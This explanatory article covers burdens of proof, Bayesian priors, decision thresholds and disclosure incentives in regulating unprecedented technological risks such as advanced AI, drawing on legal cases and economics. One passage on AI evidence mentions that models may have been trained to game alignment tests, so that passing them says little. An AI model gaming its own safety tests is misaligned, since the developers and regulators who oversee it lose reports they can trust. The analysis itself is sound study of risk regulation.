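# Burden of proof and prior probability in decisions about unprecedented technological risks

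## What do people mean by a burden of proof, and what is a prior?

A burden of proof is a rule, originally from law and debate, about who has to supply evidence for a disputed claim and who loses if the evidence falls short. A prior probability, or prior, is a statistical term for the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. People use both ideas when a new technology might do serious harm that nobody has yet seen happen. Whoever decides whether to permit, restrict or forbid the technology must then rely on largely inconclusive evidence, so the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof and which prior is used.

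In the dispute over whether governments should pause the development of more powerful AI systems, opponents of a pause often put the burden of proof on its advocates, arguing that governments do not pause most new technologies. Advocates think AI companies should bear the burden of proving that their products are safe. Some participants would rather drop the phrase and have each side state its prior and the reasons for it. One person might start from the record of new technologies in general, another from how people would treat an approaching meteor, and a third from polls of experts. These critics object that people who assign a burden of proof are choosing a comparison without saying so. For example, someone who puts the burden on supporters of vaccination because it is unusual to put things in one's body has already chosen to compare vaccines with other things people put in their bodies.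 They also object that assigning a burden stops the conversation, since the side without it seems to have nothing left to do.

Others answer that a burden of proof is itself a claim about priors. If a friend says they saw a unicorn, "the burden is on you" just means that unicorns are very improbable and that it will take a lot of evidence to change anyone's mind. Still others take the phrase to mean only that people have a duty to give reasons for whatever they assert and want others to believe, which favors neither side.

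Lawyers have had similar trouble. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), U.S. Supreme Court Justice O'Connor quoted a treatise that calls "burden of proof" one of the "slipperiest" legal terms. The law review article *Burdens of Production* (2022) repeats an older complaint about the term's "distressing ambiguity."

### Five things that go by the name

In conversation, a burden of proof is the duty to support a position once someone challenges it. *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) describes a long dispute among philosophers over who has this duty when both sides hold a position. On the egalitarian view, each side must defend its own position, so advocates and opponents of an AI pause would both have to give arguments. The rival view is that some propositions are presumptions, which stand until someone gives good enough reasons against them, so only the challenger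 has the burden of proof.

The slogan "she who asserts must prove" leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. Bodlović finds three readings of it, each of which places the burden on one side: whoever raised the issue, whoever challenges what is widely accepted, or whoever makes the positive claim. All three are easy to manipulate when the technology is new. For example, the status quo could be a world in which companies develop AI freely, or a world that does not yet contain the system they want to build. Similarly, "this model is safe" and "this model is dangerous" are both positive claims.

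Other principles assign the burden based on the people involved instead of the propositions, and these also conflict. One places it on the party with better access to the evidence, another on the party with less reason to mislead. In Bodlović's example, the owner of a used car knows the most about its condition but also wants to sell it, so it may be wiser to have the buyer investigate. An AI developer is in much the same position as the car's owner, which helps explain why people who agree on the facts disagree on who should prove what.

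Lawyers distinguish between two burdens of proof. The *burden of production* is the duty to supply evidence, on pain of losing by default. The *burden of persuasion* determines which party loses if the evidence does not reach the required strength. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, credits the American legal scholar James B. Thayer with the classic statement of this distinction, in an 1890 article. Suppose a law places both burdens on a manufacturer. A manufacturer that files no safety data fails on production, so the regulator has no evidence to weigh. One that files a thousand pages of data meets the burden of production but can still fail on persuasion if the data do not convince the regulator.

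The Schaffer case shows unusually clearly how the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, can decide a case. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents thought the education plan offered by their Maryland school district was inadequate. They moved him to a private school and sought compensation for the cost. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district bore the burden. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents because the burden had shifted. The U.S. Supreme Court returned the burden to the parents, because the party who seeks relief ordinarily carries it.

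The Court also remarked that very few cases will end in a tie. That is a fair point about ordinary civil suits, but it depends on the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of persuasion. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), nobody disputed that the employer, a food distributor, had to prove that its sales representatives fell outside the rules on overtime pay. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. American civil courts use the preponderance standard unless there is a special reason to require more, as when the government wants to revoke someone's citizenship or commit them to a psychiatric hospital. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

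Under a preponderance standard, the burden of persuasion matters only when the evidence is balanced. Under a higher standard, the party who carries the burden can lose even when they are probably right. So a demand that developers prove their technology safe is incomplete without a standard for how convincing the proof must be. "More likely safe than not" would seem too weak a test for a product that might kill millions of people, while "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" might keep almost anything off the market.

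The *default* is what happens if nobody proves anything. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from John Henry Wigmore, another American scholar of evidence. A wants M to do something and B is against it. If M remains in doubt, M does nothing and A loses. Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion and thought it worked the same way in the market, the home and the courtroom. Inaction is the default in his example, but a legislature can choose a different one. If nobody submits any evidence about a product, it stays off the market when the law requires a license before sale, but stays on sale when the law lets the company sell it until a regulator objects.

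Wigmore added that B is not "absolutely safe" in keeping quiet, because B cannot tell how little it might take to convince M. This partly answers the complaint that a burden of proof leaves one side with nothing to do, because the side without the burden takes a risk if it chooses to do nothing.

Assigning a burden of proof doesn't settle what has to be proved. *Burdens of Production* quotes Otis Fisk, who wrote in 1927 that the law first settles what someone must prove and only then decides who must prove it, though the article suggests that the two steps may depend on each other. Arguments about AI often leave unclear what has to be proved. A person can consistently ask critics to show that advanced AI could be dangerous in principle and ask a developer to show that its own model is safe. If one person has the first claim in mind and another has the second, they will seem to disagree about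 the burden of proof even though they disagree about very little.

All five choices matter because decision makers err. Permitting something harmful is a *false approval*, and prohibiting something harmless is a *false refusal*. Kaplow writes about courts, where the corresponding mistakes are letting off a party who should be liable and holding liable a party who should not be. He points out that the strictness of the proof requirement determines how errors divide between the two. He dismisses the usual reasons for picking one standard over another by asking the reader to imagine doctors using them. No sensible doctor would operate whenever the chance of disease passed fifty percent, whatever the operation. Doctors consider how likely the patient is to be ill, how much the treatment helps people who are ill, and how much it harms people who are not. A regulator who reasoned the same way would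 arrive at a *decision threshold*, the probability of harm at which permitting and prohibiting have equal expected value.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

A doctor's estimate that the patient is ill changes when a test result comes back. The probability after considering the evidence is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule connects it to the prior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

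P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is true. For a test that comes out positive or negative, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

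Suppose that one in a hundred new chemicals of a certain kind harms people, and that a laboratory test flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The test then flags a new chemical. The prior odds of harm were 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. The posterior odds are therefore 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 percent. Although the test is a good one, the chemical is still probably harmless because few chemicals of this kind are harmful.

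A second person, who knows of some reason for suspicion, starts at 50 percent. For this person, the same result raises the probability of harm to 90 percent. If the test had come back clean, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/9 and the second person would have ended at 10 percent, which is still higher than the 8 percent the first person reached after a bad result. The two agree about the test and differ only in their priors, which is why critics of burden-of-proof talk want people to state their priors openly.

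A prior often comes from a frequency in a *reference class*, the set of past cases that someone takes as a guide to the new one. The prior can depend heavily on the choice of class. According to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, roughly 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.9 percent chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, or 8.2 percent. An insurer who learned that an applicant was 80 would switch to the second class, because it fits the applicant more closely and still contains millions of people. For a new technology, the closest-fitting class may contain no past cases, and people will disagree about which broader class to use.

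### What makes a technological risk unprecedented

In this setting, a technological risk is "unprecedented" when past experience gives little guidance about it. The risks of a new car model are not unprecedented, because engineers know how cars fail and can recall the ones that do. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, covers technologies such as engineered pathogens, geoengineering and advanced AI. It warns that for risks like these there are no historical frequencies to base a probability on, so any estimate will be partly speculation, and that people can't rely on trial and error to learn how to handle them.

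People estimate probabilities even for events that have never happened. President Kennedy put the odds of a nuclear holocaust at between one in three and even, although no such war had ever taken place. He may have judged well, but there was no record to check his estimate against. The wider history of technology is also of limited help. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) accepted that the risks of emerging technologies have historically been small compared with the benefits, but named unprecedented risks as potential exceptions. If they are right, past technologies are the most reassuring reference class but are least informative about unprecedented risks, where people most want to use them.

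A good theory can make up for a missing record. Engineers can calculate the load that a bridge of a new design will bear before anyone drives across it. Where there is little theory, the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate as well as the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, provided they know an objective probability, a frequency or a logical connection between the two. For an unprecedented harm, they may have none of these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk from AI "nascent" and finds no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra writes that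 it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. If a dangerous model would pass as often as a safe one, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and a pass gives no one a reason to change their prior.

The last difficulty is that a false approval ending in a global catastrophe may leave nobody in a position to correct it. After an ordinary false approval, people notice the damage, withdraw the product and know better next time. A false refusal can do harm too, since people go without the technology's benefits while it lasts, but somebody can usually reopen the question.

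Some presumptions that set a burden of proof seem to be just priors. Bodlović gives the example "the Earth is round." Anyone who denies it has to make the case, because the evidence for it is already overwhelming. The presumption that a defendant is innocent, however, exists to protect innocent people from conviction, even if some guilty people go free as a result. A juror can honor it while knowing that most defendants turn out to be guilty. Someone who wants AI developers to prove their models safe may believe that harm is probable, which is a prior. But they might think harm quite improbable and make the same demand, because wrongly approving a model would be so much worse than wrongly refusing one, or because only the developer has the evidence. Probabilities may not be able to express all of these reasons, even if each mistake is weighted by how bad it would be, so whether people who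 argue about burdens and people who argue about priors are saying the same thing is an open question.

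## Can a burden of proof be expressed in Bayesian terms?

Much of it can, at least when someone has to decide whether to permit an act that has not happened yet. Suppose a company wants to sell a new product, and a regulator can either permit or prohibit it. The product would bring a benefit B in any case. If it is of the harmful kind, it would also do harm H, which is larger than B. Prohibiting it brings neither. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, permitting it has an expected value of

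B − p × H

and prohibiting it has an expected value of zero. The regulator does better by permitting the product as long as p is below B/H, so B/H is the decision threshold. When the harm would be twice the benefit, the threshold is 50 percent, and the regulator should permit any product that is more likely safe than harmful. The threshold falls as the possible harm grows.

### A worked example

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit. The threshold is then 0.1 percent, so the regulator should permit the product only if the odds of safety are better than 999 to 1. How much evidence that takes depends on the prior. If the prior probability of harm is 1 percent, the odds of safety start at 99 to 1 and the company has to raise them about tenfold. By Bayes' rule, it needs evidence about ten times likelier if the product is safe than if it is harmful. The same calculation for other priors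 gives very different answers:

| Prior probability of harm | Prior odds of safety | Who has to change the regulator's mind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | The company | 999 times likelier if the product is safe |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | The company | 111 times likelier if the product is safe |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | The company | About 10 times likelier if the product is safe |
| 0.05% | 1,999 to 1 | The objector | About twice as likely if the product is harmful |

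If the prior probability of harm is 0.05 percent, the company needs no evidence, because that is already below the threshold. Anyone who wants to keep the product off the market has to provide evidence that raises the probability above the threshold.

On this reading, the threshold serves as a standard of proof, and the burden of persuasion falls on whoever must move the probability across it. People can then disagree about who bears the burden because they have different priors, as in the table, or because they disagree about the stakes. Two people may share a prior of 1 percent, but if one of them thinks the harm would be only 50 times the benefit, that person's threshold is 2 percent, which is above the prior, and they will expect the objector to prove the risk.

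We can also use the numbers to estimate roughly how good the company's tests must be. Suppose a test never flags a safe product and catches a harmful one 90 percent of the time. A clean result is then ten times more likely from a safe product than from a harmful one, which lowers a 1 percent prior probability of harm to just above the threshold. A test that catches 95 percent of harmful products would bring it below the threshold. With a prior of 10 percent, the test would have to catch more than 99 percent. A clean result from a test that misses half of all harmful products only doubles the odds of safety. Ten clean results from such a test would be very strong evidence if the tests were independent, but little stronger than one if a harmful product would pass every time for the same reason.

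### Licenses and penalties

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives a rule of this kind for what he calls the regulation of future conduct. His examples include licensing drivers and nuclear power plants, approving drugs and permitting mergers. He writes Gain for what society gains by prohibiting a harmful act, and Loss for what it gives up by prohibiting a harmless one. A regulator should prohibit the act if

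P(E given harmful) / P(E given harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [Loss / Gain]

In the worked example, Loss is B and Gain is H − B, so the last ratio is 1/999. The left side is the strength of the evidence for harm, and the right side is the strength required, which depends on both the priors and the stakes.

Sometimes the stakes determine the right decision even without evidence. In one of Kaplow's medical examples, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy, and the test result is uninformative. Treatment is still the right choice if it does a sick patient 100 times as much good as it does a healthy one harm. In his reverse case, an activity is 80 percent likely to be harmful, but wrongly prohibiting it would do 100 times as much harm as rightly prohibiting it would do good. Evidence of harm would then need a likelihood ratio above 25 to justify a ban, so even fairly powerful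 evidence, with a ratio of 10, would not be enough.

The usual legal standards leave out the stakes. A preponderance standard gives the best decision only if Loss and Gain are equal. If "clear and convincing" means 75 percent, it triples the likelihood ratio that a preponderance would require in every case. In his earlier article, Kaplow illustrates the problem with a driving test. The examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe before granting a license to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary one. This is true even for the same applicant driving equally well, because a crash involving hazardous substances would do far more damage.

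Kaplow adds in a footnote that the default makes no difference in this analysis. A regulator who has a prior and a threshold can decide even if nobody submits anything, because the prior is already on one side of the threshold. A default would be needed only if the two were exactly equal. A legislature that forbids sale until the company files its data, even for products that are very probably safe, must have some other reason, such as giving the company an incentive to produce evidence.

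When a court punishes something that has already happened, the priors drop out. This is perhaps Kaplow's most surprising result. He assumes that the aim of punishment is to deter harmful acts without discouraging, or "chilling," useful ones. Imagine a court that fines factories for secretly dumping waste and is thinking of accepting slightly weaker evidence. More dumpers would expect a fine, and some would stop. More honest factories would also fear a mistaken fine, and some would give up useful work. The court should accept the weaker evidence if

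P(E given harmful) / P(E given harmless) > [Chilled × Loss] / [Deterred × Gain]

Here Chilled and Deterred measure how strongly honest factories and dumpers respond to a higher risk of a fine. The formula does not include the proportion of accused factories that are guilty. The court cannot undo the dumping, so the rule matters for how it changes the behavior of factories that have not yet decided what to do.

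The proportion of guilty factories also depends on the rule, since a rule that deters dumping leaves fewer dumpers to bring to court. If a court required enough evidence to reach a fixed probability of guilt, that requirement would itself change how probable guilt was on the same evidence. Kaplow shows that several levels of evidence might meet such a target, or none might.

The critics who want everyone to state a prior are right about licensing, where Kaplow calls priors "highly consequential" and warns against squeamishness about using them. Their advice doesn't apply to a court that fines a company after the harm is done. Many rules both decide what is allowed and influence what people do beforehand. Drug approval, for example, determines which drugs reach patients and affects which drugs companies develop. Kaplow would have regulators weigh the two effects together.

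### Is a presumption just a low prior?

A simpler translation expresses the burden of proof entirely as a prior probability. Presuming a defendant innocent would mean starting with a low probability of guilt, and presuming a technology dangerous would mean starting with a high probability of harm. People have this in mind when they say that the burden is on the friend who claims to have seen a unicorn.

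Laudan, in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, gives three reasons to reject this reading in criminal law. First, jurors probably can't make themselves believe that a defendant is innocent when they have no evidence either way. Second, they are asked only whether the prosecution has proved that the defendant did it, so an acquittal leaves open whether the defendant did. Third, a model instruction from a 1988 federal case tells jurors to presume innocence throughout their deliberations, until the government has proven guilt. A Bayesian's probability of guilt would rise gradually as the evidence came in, but jurors are supposed to maintain this presumption in full until guilt is proven.

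Laudan thinks the presumption of innocence only requires jurors to disregard the fact that the defendant is on trial. That fact is informative, since juries convict roughly 80 percent of the people who go to trial. He thinks jurors should simply admit that they have seen no proof of guilt yet.

The first objection seems the weakest when applied to regulators, because an official can use a number in a calculation without believing it. The other two are harder to answer if a presumption is a prior, but they are not a problem if it is a threshold. Jefferys, a commenter on Laudan's post who had taught at the University of Texas, replied that the difference in severity between the two mistakes belongs in the loss function, which assigns a loss to each possible outcome. Suppose convicting an innocent person has a loss of 99, acquitting a guilty one has a loss of 1, and correct verdicts have no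 loss. A jury that minimizes its expected loss will then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99 percent. The jurors can start with whatever prior they believe. If their probability of guilt rises to 90 percent, the right verdict is still "not guilty," and an acquittal doesn't imply that they think the defendant is innocent. Jefferys's defense of the Bayesian approach therefore concedes Laudan's main point, that the presumption is not a prior.

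In any single decision, a more pessimistic prior and a lower threshold have the same effect, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose one regulator thinks a product has a 1 percent chance of doing harm 1,000 times as large as its benefit, and another thinks it has a 10 percent chance of doing harm 100 times as large. The first needs evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and the second needs about 11. Nobody could tell from these demands which regulator had the more pessimistic prior. But if engineers found a way to limit the damage from an accident, the first regulator would have more reason to relax its demand, because the size of the harm was its main concern.

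Putting caution into the prior also makes it less reliable for other uses. An official who thinks the chance of harm is 1 percent, but says 10 percent to be careful, will mislead an insurer who wants to know how many claims to expect. If the official also applies a strict threshold, the same caution is counted twice.

Günther (2026) does this deliberately in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. Like Jefferys, Günther starts from how bad each kind of wrong verdict is. If wrongly convicting someone of murder is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting them, a judge should convict only above a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent. Günther then sets the prior probability of guilt at one minus this threshold, so that the judge presumes innocence more strongly when the crime is more serious. With a threshold of 90 percent, the prior is 10 percent. The judge can then convict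 only if the evidence is more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. With an even prior, the ratio would have to exceed only 9.

Günther's reason is that judges need some prior, and real frequencies are a poor source. Different judges would choose different reference classes, and some classes might make a defendant look guilty before any evidence is given. This is a serious point about trials, where people object to convicting someone because of what others have done, but it is much less persuasive for products. Under the same rule, the regulator in the worked example would start by assuming a 99.9 percent chance of harm, and the company would need evidence almost a million times likelier if the product were safe. Hardly any company could supply that, and the starting figure would not be based on anything known about the product.

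Choosing the loss function is also difficult. When Jefferys asked students in Vermont to choose losses for a death penalty case, they generally made the loss from executing an innocent person infinite, so no evidence could justify an execution. Similarly, if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, B/H falls to zero and the regulator has to prohibit any technology with any chance of causing it.

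Another worry is that the standard would vary from case to case. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow this in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in a passage quoted in DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), because it thought the parties must know from the outset how the risk of error will be allocated. A regulator could meet this requirement by calculating one threshold for a whole class of products, such as hair dyes, even though it would suit some of them badly. That is harder for an unprecedented technology, which may be the only member of its class.

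### Comparing rival accounts

*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) argues that jurors in civil cases compare the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and choose the more probable one, whereas the regulator discussed so far compares "harmful" with "not harmful." On this view, the preponderance standard requires the ratio of the probability of the plaintiff's story to that of the defendant's to be greater than one, and the usual 50 percent threshold is an oversimplification.

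Cheng's main argument is that this solves an old puzzle. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a driver was negligent, that the negligence caused a crash and that the crash injured the plaintiff's neck, and establishes each point with 60 percent probability. If the points are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so a plaintiff who has met the standard on every point should apparently lose. But any account in which exactly one point is false has a probability of about 14 percent, and the others are less probable still, so the plaintiff wins because their story is more probable than each alternative.

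The rule comes from the same reasoning as the decision threshold. Cheng starts with the losses from the two possible errors and sets them equal because civil courts have no preference between them. Cheng then sets the prior odds at 1 to 1 so that neither party starts with an advantage. This leaves only the likelihood ratio, so the plaintiff wins if the evidence is more probable on the plaintiff's story than on the defendant's.

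Cheng illustrates the effect of leaving out the prior with a well-known problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness, who identifies colors correctly 80 percent of the time, says it was blue. The probability that it was blue is only 41 percent, because green cabs are so common that mistakes about them outnumber correct sightings of blue ones. A court that started with even odds between the companies would find against the blue company. Cheng concedes that courts lose accuracy this way, and that judging stories one at a time is "almost certainly suboptimal" if the purpose of trials is to maximize social welfare.

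Maximizing welfare is much closer to what a regulator is supposed to do. Suppose a chemical is safe only if it does not cause cancer, does not harm fetuses and does not build up in rivers, and that each of these is 90 percent likely and independent of the others. The probability that all is well is then 73 percent, nine times that of any account in which exactly one thing goes wrong. A rule that chose the most probable account would therefore favor the chemical. But there is a 27 percent chance that something goes wrong, which is far too high if the harm would be many times the benefit. It seems unfair in a trial that each extra element makes the plaintiff's task harder, but it makes sense for each extra safety condition to make a license harder to get, because a product with more ways to do harm is more dangerous.

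Cheng does let a party combine possibilities within a single legal element, so a statute that made the chemical's harmfulness the only element might avoid the problem. The outcome would then depend on how the legislature had divided the question into elements.

### What the threshold leaves open

Some people would rather choose the ratio of errors directly, but DeKay shows that the level of certainty required for conviction doesn't determine that ratio alone. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many scholars have concluded from this that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 percent certain of guilt. That threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including one in which wrongful convictions are more numerous. The ratio also depends on how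 well juries tell the innocent from the guilty and on what share of defendants are guilty.

The same is true of regulators. Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 products and prohibit any with more than a 10 percent chance of harm. At the first agency, 50 of the products are harmful, and its test flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It prohibits whatever the test flags, so it makes 5 false approvals and 95 false refusals. At the second, 400 of the products are harmful, and its test also flags 90 percent of the harmful ones but only 1 percent of the harmless ones. A product that passes still has a 6 percent chance of being harmful, which is below the threshold, so the agency permits it. It makes 40 false approvals and 6 false refusals. Both agencies follow the same rule and make the best decisions they can with the tests they have, even though their errors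 make the first look timid and the second reckless.

A count of past mistakes is therefore poor evidence that an agency has set its threshold wrongly. DeKay objects to seeking a particular ratio of errors, but not to thresholds themselves. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) also rejects Blackstone's ratio as a way to set the standard of proof. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming a victim of crime. For a new medicine, the equivalent would be comparing a patient's risk of harm from the drug with their risk of staying ill without it.

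A threshold also matters only when there is something to decide. Suppose two friends are arguing about whether a new technology could cause a disaster, and one of them lowers her estimate of the probability from 10 percent to 2 percent. That is a big change of mind, but it would not change the decision of a regulator who approves a technology only if the probability of disaster is below 0.1 percent. A change from 0.12 percent to 0.08 percent would reverse the regulator's decision, though it would hardly interest the friends. Unless the friends have some decision in view, it is hard to say what either of them would have to prove.

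For this reason, it can be a mistake to bring the legal idea into ordinary argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses two skeptics, Hahn and Oaksford, who point out that the idea is confusing even in law. They cite a history by Gaskins (1992) of how the U.S. Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren shifted burdens of proof to bring about social change. Gaskins also thinks that people in public debates increasingly claim to be right just because their opponents can't refute them. A court may have to rule on that basis, since it must decide even if the evidence is poor. In a debate, failure to prove danger is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone has looked for the danger and would probably have found it.

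## What does a burden of proof do that probabilities and costs leave out?

Many laws bar a company from selling a product until it has filed data, even when a regulator could decide from a prior and a threshold alone. Courts sometimes reject claims that are probably true because too little evidence supports them. A single calculation of probabilities and costs doesn't explain such rules. They affect what companies reveal and which products they put forward. They can also prevent decisions based on too little evidence, and they let people with different priors settle a question that concerns them all.

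### Making silence costly

Suppose five companies sell similar heaters. Each has tested its own heater for safety, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Buyers see only the scores that companies publish, but they can check those. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every heater as a 3. The company with the 5 therefore publishes. The unpublished scores now average only 2.5, so the company with the 4 publishes too, then the one with the 3, then the one with the 2. Only the company with the most dangerous heater has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers can infer its score even if it stays silent.

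Economists call this "unraveling," and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) credits the argument to Paul Milgrom, who published it in 1981. Sanford Grossman published a similar one the same year. Unraveling makes disclosure laws unnecessary only if buyers know that the company has a test result and draw the right conclusion when it says nothing. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of an unprecedented technology get no such feedback. A burden of production makes up for their mistake, because a company that files nothing loses regardless of what anyone infers from its silence.

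A burden of proof also gives companies a reason to test their products. If a law only requires companies to reveal what they know, a company that has never tested its heater can truthfully say that it has nothing to reveal, and buyers will treat the heater as average. A test might raise or lower their opinion of it, so the company can't expect to gain by testing. If the law instead bars companies from selling without test results, they have to test in order to sell.

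*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) applies similar reasoning to lawsuits. Suppose a videotape shows whether the defendant was careless, and both parties know what is on it but the court does not. If the defendant has the burden of production and nobody plays the tape, the court can conclude that the defendant was careless, since a careful defendant would have played it. If the plaintiff has the burden, the court can conclude from the unplayed tape that the defendant was careful. Under either burden, the court's conclusion would be the same whether the standard of proof was 1 percent or 99 percent.

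This complicates the Bayesian account of the burden of proof. Silence is evidence, but its likelihood ratio depends on who had to speak. Take a product with a 1 percent prior probability of harm. If nobody expects the company to file anything, it is equally likely to stay silent whether the product is safe or harmful, and the probability stays at 1 percent. Suppose instead that the law requires a filing, and that 99 percent of companies with safe products comply but no company with a harmful product does. Silence is then 100 times as likely if the product is harmful, and it raises the probability of harm to just over 50 percent. A regulator can always compare a probability with a threshold, but the burden of production helps determine that probability.

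In Hay and Spier's model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favorable, and the other party never presents any. The court reaches the right answer whoever has the burden, so it can simply choose the cheaper arrangement. It should put the burden on the plaintiff if

P(careless) × plaintiff's cost of proof < P(careful) × defendant's cost of proof

Suppose it would cost an objector $1 million to prove a product harmful and the company $100,000 to prove it safe. If 1 percent of such products are harmful, putting the burden on objectors costs an average of $10,000 per product and putting it on companies costs $99,000, so objectors should have the burden even though proof costs them ten times as much. If 20 percent are harmful, the averages are $200,000 and $80,000, so companies should have it.

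The model assumes that both parties already know what the evidence shows. With a new technology, often only the developer knows. Hay and Spier count as part of an outsider's cost that they may have to search through piles of a company's files without knowing which ones matter. But sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet, and only the developer can produce it.

A later result seems to point the other way. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden of proof. The result concerns lawsuits, which usually deal with past conduct. A legislature could accept it and have injured customers prove that a company was negligent, while still making the company prove that its product is safe before selling it.

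### Discouraging bad applications

Companies can also have private information about whether a product is any good before they run the trial that a regulator demands. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models a company that knows its product is bad but would profit if the regulator approved it. Bad products sometimes pass by luck, so the company will pay for a trial if

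chance of passing × profit > cost of the trial

The regulator can keep such companies away by making the test hard enough. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the chance that a bad product passes must be no more than 50/1,000, or 5 percent. If approval is worth $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.5 percent. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts this ratio at around 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial.

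*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen if the regulator ignores profits. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running a trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, because more companies with ineffective drugs would run trials, even though the trials are as accurate as before.

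Bates and colleagues then extend the model beyond pass or fail. The regulator limits how much profit the company may make, and the limit rises with the strength of the evidence. The company can choose any formula for the limit, as long as the limit would average no more than the trial's cost if the drug were ineffective. A company that knows its drug doesn't work then has nothing to gain by running the trial.

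Statisticians call the limit on the company's earnings divided by the cost of the trial an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the drug is ineffective. A likelihood ratio is one example. If a $50 million trial gives a result that is 20 times more likely if the drug is effective than if it is ineffective, the company may earn up to 20 times $50 million, or $1 billion. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market. A company that could earn $10 billion does best by choosing an all-or-nothing formula that an ineffective drug would satisfy 0.5 percent of the time, the rate Tetenov's rule requires.

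A company that can watch the results come in can also exploit the test by stopping the trial when a useless product happens to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that remain safe no matter when the company stops. The contracts use a running score that, for an ineffective product, has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the trial costs $50 million, the regulator could let the company earn $200 million when the score reaches 10 and another $3 billion when it reaches 100. An ineffective product would then earn at most $20 million on average from the first stage and $30 million from the second, which together only cover the cost of the trial.

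Real drug regulators don't cap profits. Bates and colleagues estimate that a company testing a placebo for a $10 billion market would lose $44 million on average if two trials both had to succeed, but gain $444 million if one success were enough. They acknowledge that their estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs.

All these models work best when the company knows that its product is bad, which is a serious limitation for new technologies. Tetenov shows that the rule can still work when companies are unsure, but not if an excellent product would earn far more than a mediocre one. In one of his examples, a company that thinks its product is 90 percent likely to be bad still pays for the trial, because a good product would earn 20 times what the trial costs.

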